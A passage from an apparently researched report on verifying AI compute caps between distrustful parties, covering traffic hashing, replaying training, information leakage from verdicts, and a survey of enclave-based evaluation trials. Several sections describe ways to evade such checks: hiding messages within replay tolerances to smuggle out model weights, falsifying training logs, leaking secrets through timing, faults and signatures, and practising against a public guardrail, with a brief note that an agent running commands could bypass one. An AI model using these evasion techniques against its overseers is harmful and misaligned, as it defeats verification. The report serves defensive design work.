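7. The developer delivers the matching traffic to that room, along with the settings needed to repeat the computation.
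8. Computers in the room hash the traffic again, compare it with the inspector's hashes, repeat the computation and apply the agreed rule. They release a result only if they all agree.

A developer who can't produce traffic with the right hash fails the challenge. If the hash is right but the repeated computation gives a different result, the sides have to investigate, because the cause could be a technical fault rather than cheating. The developer can still lie in the list at step 5, but the lie has to be consistent with traffic they can no longer change.

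An inspector who receives only hashes can still recover the traffic if its contents are easy to guess. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* considers a chatbot that sends its answers one token at a time. If each hash covered one token and nothing unpredictable, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look up the match. One specialised chip working for a month could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens. Hashing a hundred packets together prevents this guessing.

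Storage is affordable. The same paper estimates that for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, assuming one hash per token, which is wasteful, the inspector would store 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the developer would store 1,260 petabytes of traffic. The developer's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

A more serious weakness is that nobody has built the system. The paper's software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Specialised hardware already processes traffic at that speed for other purposes, so the speed problem is probably solvable. The design also focuses on *inference*, using a finished model to answer requests. For training, the system overview says the perimeter might have to enclose the whole cluster. Otherwise, the taps would have to read the links between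 the chips, which carry far more data.

### How many samples are enough?

Suppose a fraction p of the records is false and the program checks n of them at random. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, so all n checks miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance, and the inspector needs 3,000 to get back to 95%. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million. These figures hold only if the program recognises every false record it draws and the developer can't predict the draw.

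The size of p depends on how the developer cheats and when it has to commit. Suppose a run takes 120 days on the 30,000 H100 chips of the earlier example, which puts it about a third over the cap. The developer omits 40 days from the log and claims that one hour of training led from the last checkpoint before the gap to the first one after it. If the developer hands over hourly records at the end, only one of the 1,920 records is false, and 300 checks have about a 15% chance of finding it.

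If the developer has to commit to its records every hour during the run, it must also supply records for the missing 40 days. A third of the 2,880 hourly records are then false, and ten random checks have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If the developer claims that the chips were idle, the program can count those hours as if the chips had run at full speed, as it could for missing logs. This seems to me the strongest reason to require commitments during training.

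An inspector could also look at suspicious records first. Xia and colleagues ranked records by sudden jumps in the reported training error and in the size of the weight updates, then drew extra samples from the top of the list. For two kinds of tampering with the learning rate, audits took 49% and 67% less time than with plain random sampling. For skipped updates, whose records looked ordinary, audits took 38% longer. The researchers chose the sample sizes knowing where the planted deviations were, which a real inspector wouldn't know. Plain random sampling is safer against a rival developer, because the developer writes the numbers used in the ranking.

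### Why the same computation can give different numbers

To check a sampled stretch of training, the program loads the checkpoint from the start of that stretch, repeats the training on the committed data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) pointed out that repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original.

Comparing hashes works only if the two results match to the last bit, and they often don't, because computers round. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip model, the software and the *batch size* (the number of requests processed together).

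In tests on models that turn text into lists of numbers, *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that changing the batch size altered the results by only about 10^-7 with 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-4 with 16-bit arithmetic. In a chatbot, however, a tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and that changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always picked the word it rated most likely.

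Karvonen and colleagues accept some differences between the original output and the replay, and test whether they are larger than rounding would explain. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. When the provider is honest, over 98% of the tokens match. In tests on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the researchers could tell almost perfectly from 300 tokens whether a provider had secretly switched to a cheaper version with weights rounded to 4 bits.

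Including several types of GPU in the honest baseline weakened the test, and the standard score couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in how randomly the largest model chose its words. A different scoring method helped, as did using the same hardware and software on both sides.

Any tolerance also lets a dishonest developer hide messages, because it can choose among several answers that would all pass. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates this hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the developer controls every answer, but it explains the interest in exact replay.

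Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the apparent noise isn't random. In tests with two widely used inference programs, repeated runs gave identical results as long as the chip model, software versions, weights, batch size and division of work among the chips stayed the same. This held even when the runs used different physical chips of the same model. The only exceptions were a few routines for compressed models. These routines use *atomic additions*, in which parallel threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish.

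Cankaya also wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. In one test on part of a 4-billion-parameter model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched the GPU's exactly, so an inspector might be able to check a computation without trusting any AI chip. The software is slow, but Cankaya's estimates imply that around 30 server processors could check 3,200 sampled requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token.

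*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) is more cautious. It also lists drivers, the order of requests and the contents of caches among the things to record, and it warns that even a complete record doesn't guarantee an exact match. The two sides would have to test exact replay on the developer's system before treating a mismatch as evidence.

### Replaying a training run

Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference, because the standard software for adjusting the weights often uses atomic additions and many chips have to combine their results at every step. Cankaya tested only inference and lists training as a limitation. According to Cankaya, frontier training already favours alternatives without atomic additions because they make runs more stable and easier to reproduce.

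Two recent projects have replayed real training exactly. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. But they trained only a small set of added weights and left the rest of the model unchanged.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch at the company Gensyn. Anyone can repeat a step of its training on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get an identical result. The results match because the software adds numbers in a fixed order on every machine, which makes it somewhat slower. It also feeds in the data in the same order however many machines take part. The model is about 250 times smaller than the one in the compute-cap example, and Gensyn published all the data and checkpoints, so the project didn't have to protect any secrets.

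Reinforcement learning may be easier to check than its complexity suggests, because much of the work is inference, in which the model generates answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that developers working with slime, an open-source reinforcement-learning project, have built on exactly repeatable inference to make this kind of training fully reproducible.

At the scale of the compute cap, even sampling takes a long time. A rack of 72 H100s would need about 17 days to repeat one hour of training on 30,000 of them, so the ten hourly checks in the earlier example would take almost six months. With a checkpoint every minute, each replay would take about seven hours, and ten would take three days. But a 90-day run would then produce about 130,000 checkpoints of roughly five terabytes each, so the developer would need 650 petabytes of storage. *OVIG* (2026) also divides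 training into intervals of adjustable length, and deleting whatever the random draw does not select, as *SciCheck* does, would greatly reduce the storage.

If exact replay proves impossible at this scale, the program can allow a small distance between the weights. *SciCheck* compares the error with how far the weights moved during the stretch:

d = ‖W′ − W_end‖ / ‖W_end − W_start‖,

where W′ is the result of the replay and the other two are the committed weights. An honest stretch gives a small d. The two sides would have to agree on a threshold, and a developer could try to hide small changes below it.

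Replaying samples also works better for some rules than for others. Donaghy and colleagues object that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor and that random checks would probably miss them, so they want volunteers to collectively check every step. This objection hardly matters for a compute cap, because a few examples barely change the total. To enforce a ban on certain training data, where the objection matters a lot, the program might add statistical tests of whether the weights fit the declared data.

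### Work that nobody recorded

Inspectors can look for unrecorded work on the declared chips by comparing what the chips could have done with what the records explain. Rounding errors can help reveal such work. If a developer processes a secret request alongside the declared ones, the batch size changes, which often changes the last digits of the declared results. An exact replay with the declared batch size would then fail. Some developers now use software whose results don't depend on the batch size, which removes this clue. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that preserves it.

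The inspector can also test whether a machine's memory has room for a hidden model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes filling the memory with random data and then asking for the contents of random positions. A machine secretly storing something else would have to fetch part of the answer from another server, which takes one or two microseconds instead of about a tenth of a microsecond. According to the overview, there is no known demonstration that a network probe can measure this difference between servers.

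None of these methods covers chips the developer never declared, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly excludes them. Finding those chips takes other evidence, such as sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers or intelligence. This evidence doesn't have to account for every chip. If it could rule out more than 3,000 hidden H100s, a secret run of 10^26 operations would take at least two and a half years, compared with three months on 30,000.

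## What does a pass or fail answer still reveal?

A verdict has to reveal something to be useful to the inspector. In the example program, a "pass" means the developer's total was below about 9.1 × 10^25 operations, which the developer has agreed to disclose. But the verdict, or the way it arrives, might also disclose something the developer never agreed to. Limiting the output to a few agreed words lets the developer calculate how much information can leak, though it doesn't remove the risk.

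### Counting the bits

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict that can only be "pass" or "fail" therefore carries at most one bit on average, and usually less. If the inspector is already 95% sure of a pass, the average is about 0.29 bits. With four possible words the maximum is two bits, because log₂ 4 = 2. In general, k verdicts from a list of A possible answers carry at most

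k × log₂ A bits.

This limit holds even if both sides missed hidden code in their audit, as long as the inspector sees nothing except the agreed words. It protects the weights very well. The hypothetical model has 4 × 10^11 parameters, which take up about 6.4 × 10^12 bits at two bytes each. At two bits per verdict and a thousand verdicts a day, leaking them all would take almost nine million years.

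Short secrets are much less safe than long ones. Seven bits can give the number of layers in any model with up to 128 layers, and one bit can reveal whether the developer uses a particular training method. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 128 verdicts if each verdict is one of four possible words. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore warns that even "single-digit bits" of leakage from the room where the check runs could matter.

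### Finding a secret number with 20 questions

Suppose the inspector may set a new cap for every check. The developer's true total is 7.2 × 10^25, but the inspector knows only that it is below 10^26. Leaving out the safety margin, the first few checks could go like this, in units of 10^25 operations:

| Check | Cap set by the inspector | Verdict | The total is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | fail | 5 and 10 |
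| 2 | 7.5 | pass | 5 and 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.25 | fail | 6.25 and 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.875 | fail | 6.875 and 7.5 |

Each check halves the range, so after 20 checks the inspector knows the total to about one part in a million (1/2^20) of the original range. An inspector who also learns the number of training tokens from another source can calculate the size of the model by division.

Fixing the cap in the agreed program stops this search, because asking the same question about the same evidence gives the same answer. The plan that both sides sign must also fix the inputs, because an inspector who could change them could still vary the effective cap. For example, if the inspector could add a dummy record of 5 × 10^25 operations to the logs, the program would in effect test the developer against a cap of 5 × 10^25. The inspector could also vary the effective cap by adjusting the margin or choosing which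 days to count.

The search also depends on choosing each cap after hearing the previous verdict. If the inspector had to submit all 20 caps in advance, the inspector would learn only which of 21 intervals contains the total, which is about 4.4 bits instead of 20. But 20 questions about 20 different binary digits of a key reveal 20 bits even when submitted in advance, so the developer needs to read the questions as well as count them.

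### Budgets and reruns

Some checks don't work with a fixed list. Rowstron's AI auditor, which can answer only true, false, unsure or error, gets its questions from another AI system that plans each one based on earlier answers. Rowstron therefore limits the number of questions instead. A limit of 40 caps the leakage at 80 bits per session, and the developer could also approve each question beforehand. This limit may be tight, since seven of the 21 audits in the main test used more than 40 questions. It may also be too loose if it resets each session, because four sessions could reveal a whole 256-bit key. The limit should apply across sessions for as long as the secret stays valuable.

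A compute check can manage with far fewer verdicts. The program can replay 300 sampled stretches of training inside the enclave and release one verdict on all of them. Routine monitoring can combine verdicts too. The system overview describes a system that would screen millions of workloads a day. A separate yes or no for each of a million workloads could leak a million bits a day, while one daily verdict on all of them leaks at most one bit. With a single verdict, however, the inspector doesn't know which workload caused a "fail".

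How many checks to allow is partly a political decision. War on the Rocks describes how, in the 1963 nuclear test ban negotiations, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspectors could tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty was acceptable, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Two sides negotiating a limit on the number of verdicts could at least calculate the most information each proposed limit would allow to leak.

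They also need a rule for reruns. If a power failure interrupts a check, a rerun with the same program, evidence and nonce should give the verdict the first attempt would have given. A rerun that changes any of these is a new question and should count against the budget.

Allowing "undecided" and "error" as answers raises the most a check can reveal from one bit to two. The developer might prefer to merge them into "no verdict", which would lower the maximum to about 1.6 bits. That seems bad for the inspector, who could no longer tell a missing log, which may be an accident, from a file that doesn't match its commitment, which is much more suspicious. The bigger danger to the developer is an error that the inspector can provoke. If the inspector's test data make the program run out of memory only when the model is above a certain size, "error" reveals something about the model's size.

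### Silence, delay and deliberate faults

The bit count assumes that the inspector sees only the words, but a program can also leak a secret by hanging or crashing. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues explain in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that a program with a single output at the end leaks at most about one bit per run this way, but a program that sends messages while it runs can leak much more. Imagine a verification program that counts from 1 to 200 to show its progress, but hangs or crashes at 81 if the model has 81 layers. The inspector can learn the number of layers from where the count stops.

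Several well-known tools for finding leaks accept programs of this kind as secure. Askarov and colleagues also prove that a program the tools accept can't leak a secret much faster than by counting through its possible values. At a million messages a second, leaking a 32-bit number this way would take up to 72 minutes, and leaking a 256-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. Progress messages therefore seriously endanger short secrets, and a joint check should not send them.

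The delay before a verdict can reveal even more than silence. Zhang, Askarov and Myers note in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time at which a system sends a message can in principle encode unlimited information. If a verdict may arrive at any moment within an hour, and the inspector can tell milliseconds apart, there are 3.6 million possible arrival times, which can encode almost 22 bits, compared with two for the word itself.

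Holding the verdict back until a set time limits what its timing can reveal. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a component that delays a system's outputs and can keep the leakage below any chosen limit, with some loss of performance. The timing of a verdict that can leave only on the hour during one particular day carries at most 4.6 bits, and a single agreed release time reduces that to zero. Rowstron suggests giving every answer after a constant time, such as 20 minutes, but didn't implement this. For a replay that takes days, the sides would have to set a release date late enough for the slowest run they consider plausible. If the program hasn't finished by then, the enclave should release "error", so that even a hang produces one of the agreed words.

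Faults are harder to deal with because somebody may cause them on purpose. *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) describes an attack on security chips, such as those in smart cards, that reveals bits of a secret key even if the chip checks every result before releasing it. Suppose an attacker briefly disturbs a step that matters only when a certain bit of the key is 1. The bit is 0 if the chip still gives the correct answer, and 1 if it withholds the answer.

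The design in the system overview has a similar weakness, because computers belonging to different parties must agree before anything leaves the room. The inspector could supply a computer rigged to disagree whenever the next bit of a secret is 1, then learn that bit from the missing verdict. The overview therefore calls for an agreed limit on faults, beyond which the sides become suspicious, but leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries they should accept.

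A limit on faults also allows more leakage than the limit itself suggests, because which checks fail carries information. With 1,000 checks and at most three faults, there are about 167 million possible patterns of failure, or 27 bits. With 12 checks and at most one fault, there are 13 patterns, or 3.7 bits. So it helps to limit the number of checks as well as the number of faults.

### The output gate

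The *output gate* is the equipment through which every message to the inspector has to pass. Most of the hardware in this version comes from the system overview:

1. The gate waits until every party's computer has reached the same verdict.
2. The gate puts the verdict into a signed message of fixed length, which contains the hashes of the program and the evidence and one of the agreed words.
3. It holds the message until the set time and then sends it as light along an optical fibre.
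4. Equipment controlled by the developer turns the light into an electrical signal and back into light. A rigged transmitter might hide data in slight changes of wavelength, but these don't survive the conversion.
5. A glass splitter gives both sides the same message. Another copy goes back to the device that sent it, so the inspector's equipment can check that the developer re-sent the message unchanged.

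The developer can compare its copy with a verdict it has calculated itself, and the inspector can check the signature. Neither has to trust the other's electronics, though both have to inspect the splitters, which contain no electronics.

The signature can leak information. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so the same message can have many valid signatures. By trying about a million random numbers, a rigged device could make the last 20 bits of a signature match part of a secret. One way to prevent this is to sign all four possible messages before the evidence enters the enclave, while the device's memory is empty and it has no secrets to leak. The gate then releases one signed message and destroys the other three. The messages can be signed this early because the developer's commitments already supply the hashes of the evidence.

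The complete gate exists only as a design so far, and people will need to build it and try to break it before either side can rely on it.

### What the inspector gives up

These precautions protect the developer, but they also mean the inspector learns less. A developer who used 3 × 10^25 operations gets the same "pass" as one who used 9 × 10^25, although the second is much more likely to break the cap with its next model. The inspector also can't tell whether the program passed a run for a good reason or because of a mistake that someone reading the logs would have noticed.

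A bare answer also can't show that the question was badly framed. One of Rowstron's standard questions was whether all the cryptographic code in a software project was correct. For three of the projects the system concluded that it wasn't, but an AI coding tool with full access to the files judged that the question didn't apply. Someone who had seen the files could have pointed this out. Rowstron warns against relying on the final one-word answer and recommends reading the longer summary that the inspector's AI compiles from the individual answers. A compute check that produces only a single verdict would have no individual answers to summarize.

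### The case for slightly richer answers

The inspector can reasonably ask for a few more possible answers. For example, the program could replace "pass" with three bands: below 50% of the cap, 50 to 75%, and 75 to 100%. Together with "fail", "undecided" and "error", this makes six answers, which reveal at most 2.6 bits per check instead of two. In return, the inspector would get a warning when a developer comes close to the cap.

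After a "fail", the program could also name the hashes of the suspect records, as the system overview suggests. The inspector already has these hashes, but identifying one of 2,880 hourly records reveals up to 11.5 bits. It also lets the inspector ask about a particular hour instead of accusing the developer in general terms. Rowstron mentions giving probabilities instead of a single answer. A whole-number percentage has 101 possible values, so it would reveal up to 6.7 bits.

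The developer can reply that a more detailed answer gives rigged equipment more room to hide a message. If several records are suspect, the choice of which one to name can encode a secret, and so can the last digit of a percentage. The program can remove some of this freedom, for example by always naming the earliest suspect record. When the program tests a model's behaviour, exact scores can also reveal how the model did on a single question, because the inspector can run the test twice, leave out that question the second time, and compare the scores. And the computers behind the gate have to agree exactly, so a rounding difference that wouldn't affect a "pass" could turn 71% into 72% and block the output.

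The developer can also point out that repeated answers reveal more than a single one. According to War on the Rocks, a series of narrow attestations may reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments. An adversary could combine them with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring, and analyse the stored answers again later with better tools. Monthly bands would also show how fast the developer was scaling up. Bare verdicts reveal less, but they still expose the timing of training runs if each new run triggers a check. The sides could hide the timing by checking on fixed dates and releasing a "pass" for periods without a run.

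According to War on the Rocks, the monitored party should be able to verify what the other side collected, retained and disclosed through the agreed channels. The gate gives the developer a copy of every message, which lets the developer check what was disclosed, but the gate can't stop the inspector from remembering the answers.

For a few checks a year, wide bands fixed in the program seem worth the small amount of extra information they reveal, while percentages probably reveal too much. Releasing the hashes of suspect records is more useful as one stage of an agreed investigation after a "fail" than as part of every verdict.

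## What has been built, and how well did it work?

As of late 2026, nobody has published a trial in which two parties checked a cap on training compute inside a neutral enclave. Researchers have built smaller systems that each cover part of the design. Most test a finished model or search a set of files, which is easier than checking a training run because the program doesn't have to establish what happened months earlier.

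### What the protection costs

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. In their protocol, an enclave can *quantise* the developer's model before the audit, which means rounding its weights so that it needs less memory. The enclave signs a report with the hashes of both versions, so the developer can't pass off an unrelated model as the quantised one. After the audit, users can send questions to the model in another enclave, which first checks that the model's hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed report that links it to the audited model and its score.

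The last step protects users who insist on the signed report, but it doesn't show which models the developer runs for itself.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1, a public model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, after rounding its weights to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests: multiple-choice questions (a test called MMLU), summarising texts, and ToxicChat, a collection of user messages that includes attempts to provoke harmful answers. They compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with a GPU, which ran the model at higher precision:

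| Set-up | Rent per hour | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 cores | $0.38 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| 4 cores, no enclave | $0.19 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| 8 cores, no enclave | $0.38 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.89 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of cores without one, but it cost 2.2 times as much per token, mostly because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent an eight-core machine to run the enclave on four cores. They also report a cost of 21.7 times GPU inference, but that figure is for the four cores without an enclave. By their numbers, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

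Even so, a million tokens of answers would cost only about $58. The bigger problem is that they would take more than six days.

The three set-ups without a GPU all ran the same compressed model, but their accuracy scores differed by up to four percentage points because the model chose its words partly at random. With an agreed pass mark of 50%, the model would have passed on two set-ups and failed on the third. Fixing the random seed would at least make the result repeatable.

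The researchers played all the parties themselves and used a public model and public tests, so the prototype did not test the protocol with real adversaries or real secrets. The published protocol also has no protection against someone reusing an old report, a flaw that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system. Schnabl and colleagues say a real deployment would need this protection.

Enclaves that include GPUs can handle much larger models. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The model ran on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs in an enclave supplied by Tinfoil. This is the vendor's account, published on Tinfoil's own blog.

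Pour Demain wanted to examine the model's internals as well as its answers. One of its staff had already argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks. The trial therefore used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that copies out the model's *activations*, the numbers each layer computes while the model produces an answer.

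The enclave's protection slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in normal operation and by 33.4% with vllm-lens attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma also mention a 38% slowdown, which seems to come from a second model they don't name.

This extra slowdown comes mostly from sending instructions to the GPU one at a time, and little of it comes from the copying. Producing one token takes hundreds of GPU operations, and the main processor normally records the whole sequence once and then starts it with a single instruction per token. vllm-lens has to step in at each layer, so it turns the recording off. The processor then sends every instruction separately, and in an enclave each one crosses an encrypted link. When the testers turned the recording off without attaching vllm-lens, the protection still slowed the second model by 33.1%.

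These percentages compare runs with and without protection in the same mode. The second model took 0.445 seconds in normal, unprotected operation and 2.168 seconds when inspected inside an enclave, almost five times as long. Most of that increase would occur even without an enclave, since inspecting the unprotected model took 1.567 seconds. Tinfoil suggests turning the recording off only for the layers under inspection, but nobody has reported trying this.

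Activations reveal far more than a verdict, and an auditor who collected enough of them might learn a lot about the weights. Pour Demain's design limits and monitors what leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar design and concludes that the enclaves are ready for production but the layer for examining the model still has to be built and tested.

The trial shows that this kind of layer can run at a large scale, but not whether it would stop a thief, because the weights of GLM-5.1 are public and nobody had a reason to steal them. Tinfoil's account gives running times but no findings about the model, so it isn't clear how useful the access was to the auditor.

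### How far to trust the answers

Rowstron tested his AI auditor on the code behind 21 published computer-science papers. For each project, the auditor had to establish whether the code implemented the system in the paper, whether the paper's results seemed to come from that code, and whether the code was complete and tested. It also had to rate the code's quality and check any cryptography. An audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

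Since the papers had been published, the expected answer to the first two questions was "yes" for every project. The system answered "yes" in 37 of 42 cases. Rowstron looked at the five exceptions and thought the system was probably right. One was StreamBox, whose source files were empty skeletons.

The other questions had no answer key, so Rowstron compared the results with those of Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool with full access to the files. The two sets of results differed on 11 of the 105 answers. In three of those cases, the one-word answers matched but the reasons differed.

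This is a fairly weak test of accuracy. Both systems used Google's Gemini models, so they may miss the same errors. The coding tool had access to the auditor's conclusions, and Rowstron didn't check every statement by hand.

The disagreements are more informative than the overall rate. The system correctly found that StreamBox's code didn't implement the paper, but then reported that the code seemed complete and tested, and rated it a good prototype. It kept no memory between questions, which helps prevent leaks but meant it couldn't use its earlier finding. When Rowstron reran the audit with the wrong paper, the system judged the same files incomplete.

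For another project, bpftime, the system reported insecure home-made cryptography, but the coding tool found only standard functions from a well-known library. The system also misidentified the project's main language as Python and missed a large set of tests written in C++.

Rowstron's prototype also lacked the hardware protection because the computer didn't support enclaves, so he emulated both the enclave and its attestation. The auditor sent material from the files to a Gemini model on Google's servers. If the files belonged to a rival of Google, this would give Google the material the enclave was meant to protect. Rowstron also describes a version with a small model inside the enclave, but the evaluation didn't use it.

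The demonstration that counts a user's work and personal chats runs in a real enclave supplied by Tinfoil. Its creators have published the code and a website where people can try writing and signing a plan. The software carries out example plans from start to finish. But the user and the AI company in the main example are fictional, and the creators gave no figures for how often the model sorts chats correctly. They describe it as a basic prototype and hope someone will use it for a real problem.

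A test that makes mistakes will still make them inside a perfect enclave. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves to users that an AI agent's responses went through a *guardrail*, a program that checks for harmful or false content. The guardrail's code is public, while the agent's set-up is private. An Amazon enclave starts the guardrail, records its hash and then loads the agent. Each response can come with a signed report containing hashes of the guardrail and the response.

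The researchers tried to cheat by separately changing a line of the guardrail, a byte of the signed report, and the response shown to the user. The user's check detected all three changes. Responses took 34% longer on average than without an enclave. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small server that would otherwise have been enough, but still less than $5 a day.

These three attacks all tampered with the software or its output. A dishonest developer could instead leave the guardrail untouched and fool it. Because the code is public, the developer can practise on a copy until harmful responses get through, and the signed report will still be valid. The guardrails also made mistakes when nobody was trying to fool them. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

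In the researchers' experiments, the language models behind the agent and the guardrail ran on outside services. The report could prove what the enclave program was set to send to those services, but not which models answered. They also say that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might get around the guardrail, so they suggest letting developers load only text, not code.

Practising on a public copy of the program would help a developer less if the program checks a compute cap, because knowing how it counts operations doesn't make a training run smaller. The developer could still look for records that the program misreads.

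### Two organisations with real secrets

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has run two trials in which one organisation supplied the model and another supplied the test. The first, in 2024, involved staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic provided an open-source model, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, as a stand-in for its own. The test consisted of five rows from a biology dataset and ran on an Nvidia H100 in an enclave.

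OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial missed its main goal because neither side had anything secret to protect, though it did show what security features were still missing.

On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial that used real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. AVERI tested it with prompts that MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, had held back and never shown to any model. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own secret prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

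The evaluators tested Gemini on their prompts inside an enclave with one H100 and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. OpenMined's software, PySyft, collected the code from both sides and ran it only after both had approved it. The evaluators never saw Gemini's weights, and Google never saw the prompts or the model's responses.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a large AI company and an outside evaluator can agree to such an arrangement. Google's lawyers and security staff had to approve putting a commercial model into a system that runs other people's code.

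But in the trial, unlike in the design for a compute check, AVERI decrypted the model's full responses and its staff judged them. Revealing the responses is reasonable for a chatbot, because Google already sells its answers to the public, but it meant that the trial did not test a gate that releases only a verdict.

Google built the model, owned the data centre, and provided the service that signs and verifies the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but the build isn't reproducible because it uses private signing keys. AVERI also accepted some code from Google that nobody outside the company had inspected.

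Trask and colleagues say the set-up adds less than 5% to the computation, but they cite an Nvidia article for this figure and report no measurement of their own. They also don't publish the model's scores. The trial shows that the evaluation could run under these conditions, but it provides little evidence of how well it ran. Larger models would need many connected GPUs, which the team plans to try next.

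### Pilots that record and repeat computations

None of these systems recorded what a group of AI chips did or repeated part of a training run. Two companies are building hardware that could help with this. One of them, Amodo, is attaching network taps to a rack of H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It plans to repeat recorded computations and compare the results using the method of Karvonen and colleagues, which distinguishes harmless rounding differences from a change of model. It is also working on packet hashing, power measurements and ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped.

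This pilot resembles the recording procedure in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, but only at the scale of a rack. If it works, it should show whether taps can keep up with real traffic and how often honest computations fail to match. The comparison method was designed for finished models, so even a successful pilot would not show that it works for replaying training.

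Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers where a government-funded *red team* tries to defeat verification methods. The red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This arrangement is good because a company that chose its own tests could avoid the difficult ones. Amodo describes both projects as under way but gives no results for either.

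### Who had to trust whom

The following table compares the software trials. The pilots by Amodo and Lucid aren't in it because their results aren't public.

| Trial | Who agreed on the code | Host | What was secret | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | The researchers, acting for every party | Amazon | Nothing: public model and tests | Scores and signed reports |
| Rowstron | The researcher, acting for every party | An ordinary computer with an emulated enclave | Nothing: public code, treated as private | True, false, unsure or error |
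| Chat-sorting demonstration | Two fictional parties | Tinfoil | The user's chats | Counts of work and personal chats |
| Pour Demain's trial | Pour Demain, with Tinfoil's support | Tinfoil | Nothing: public weights | Activations and running times |
| Jin and colleagues | The researchers, who published the guardrail | Amazon | The agent's set-up | Responses with signed reports |
| Trask and colleagues | Google and each evaluator, with some code uninspected | Google | Gemini's weights and the evaluators' prompts | Full responses, for the evaluators only |

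None of these trials involved parties that truly distrusted each other. The Google trial came closest, because both sides had real secrets to protect. But they had chosen to work together, and people from Google, AVERI, Singapore's institute, MLCommons and OpenMined wrote the technical report jointly. The stakes were also limited, since a bad score might have embarrassed Google but wouldn't have stopped it from training its next model, as a failed compute check might.

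Cooperative partners can find out whether the software runs, how slow it is and how much legal work it requires. They are less likely to find flaws an opponent would exploit, since nobody in these trials stood to gain by spending months looking for them. WhatsApp's system looked sound until Meta paid outsiders to attack it. Lucid's red team has a similar task, so its results should be better evidence about security than another trial between partners.

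No trial used a neutral host. Amazon and Tinfoil had no stake in the results, but each had sole control of its own machines. Google hosted the test of its own model.

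## Who should host the hardware and hold its keys?

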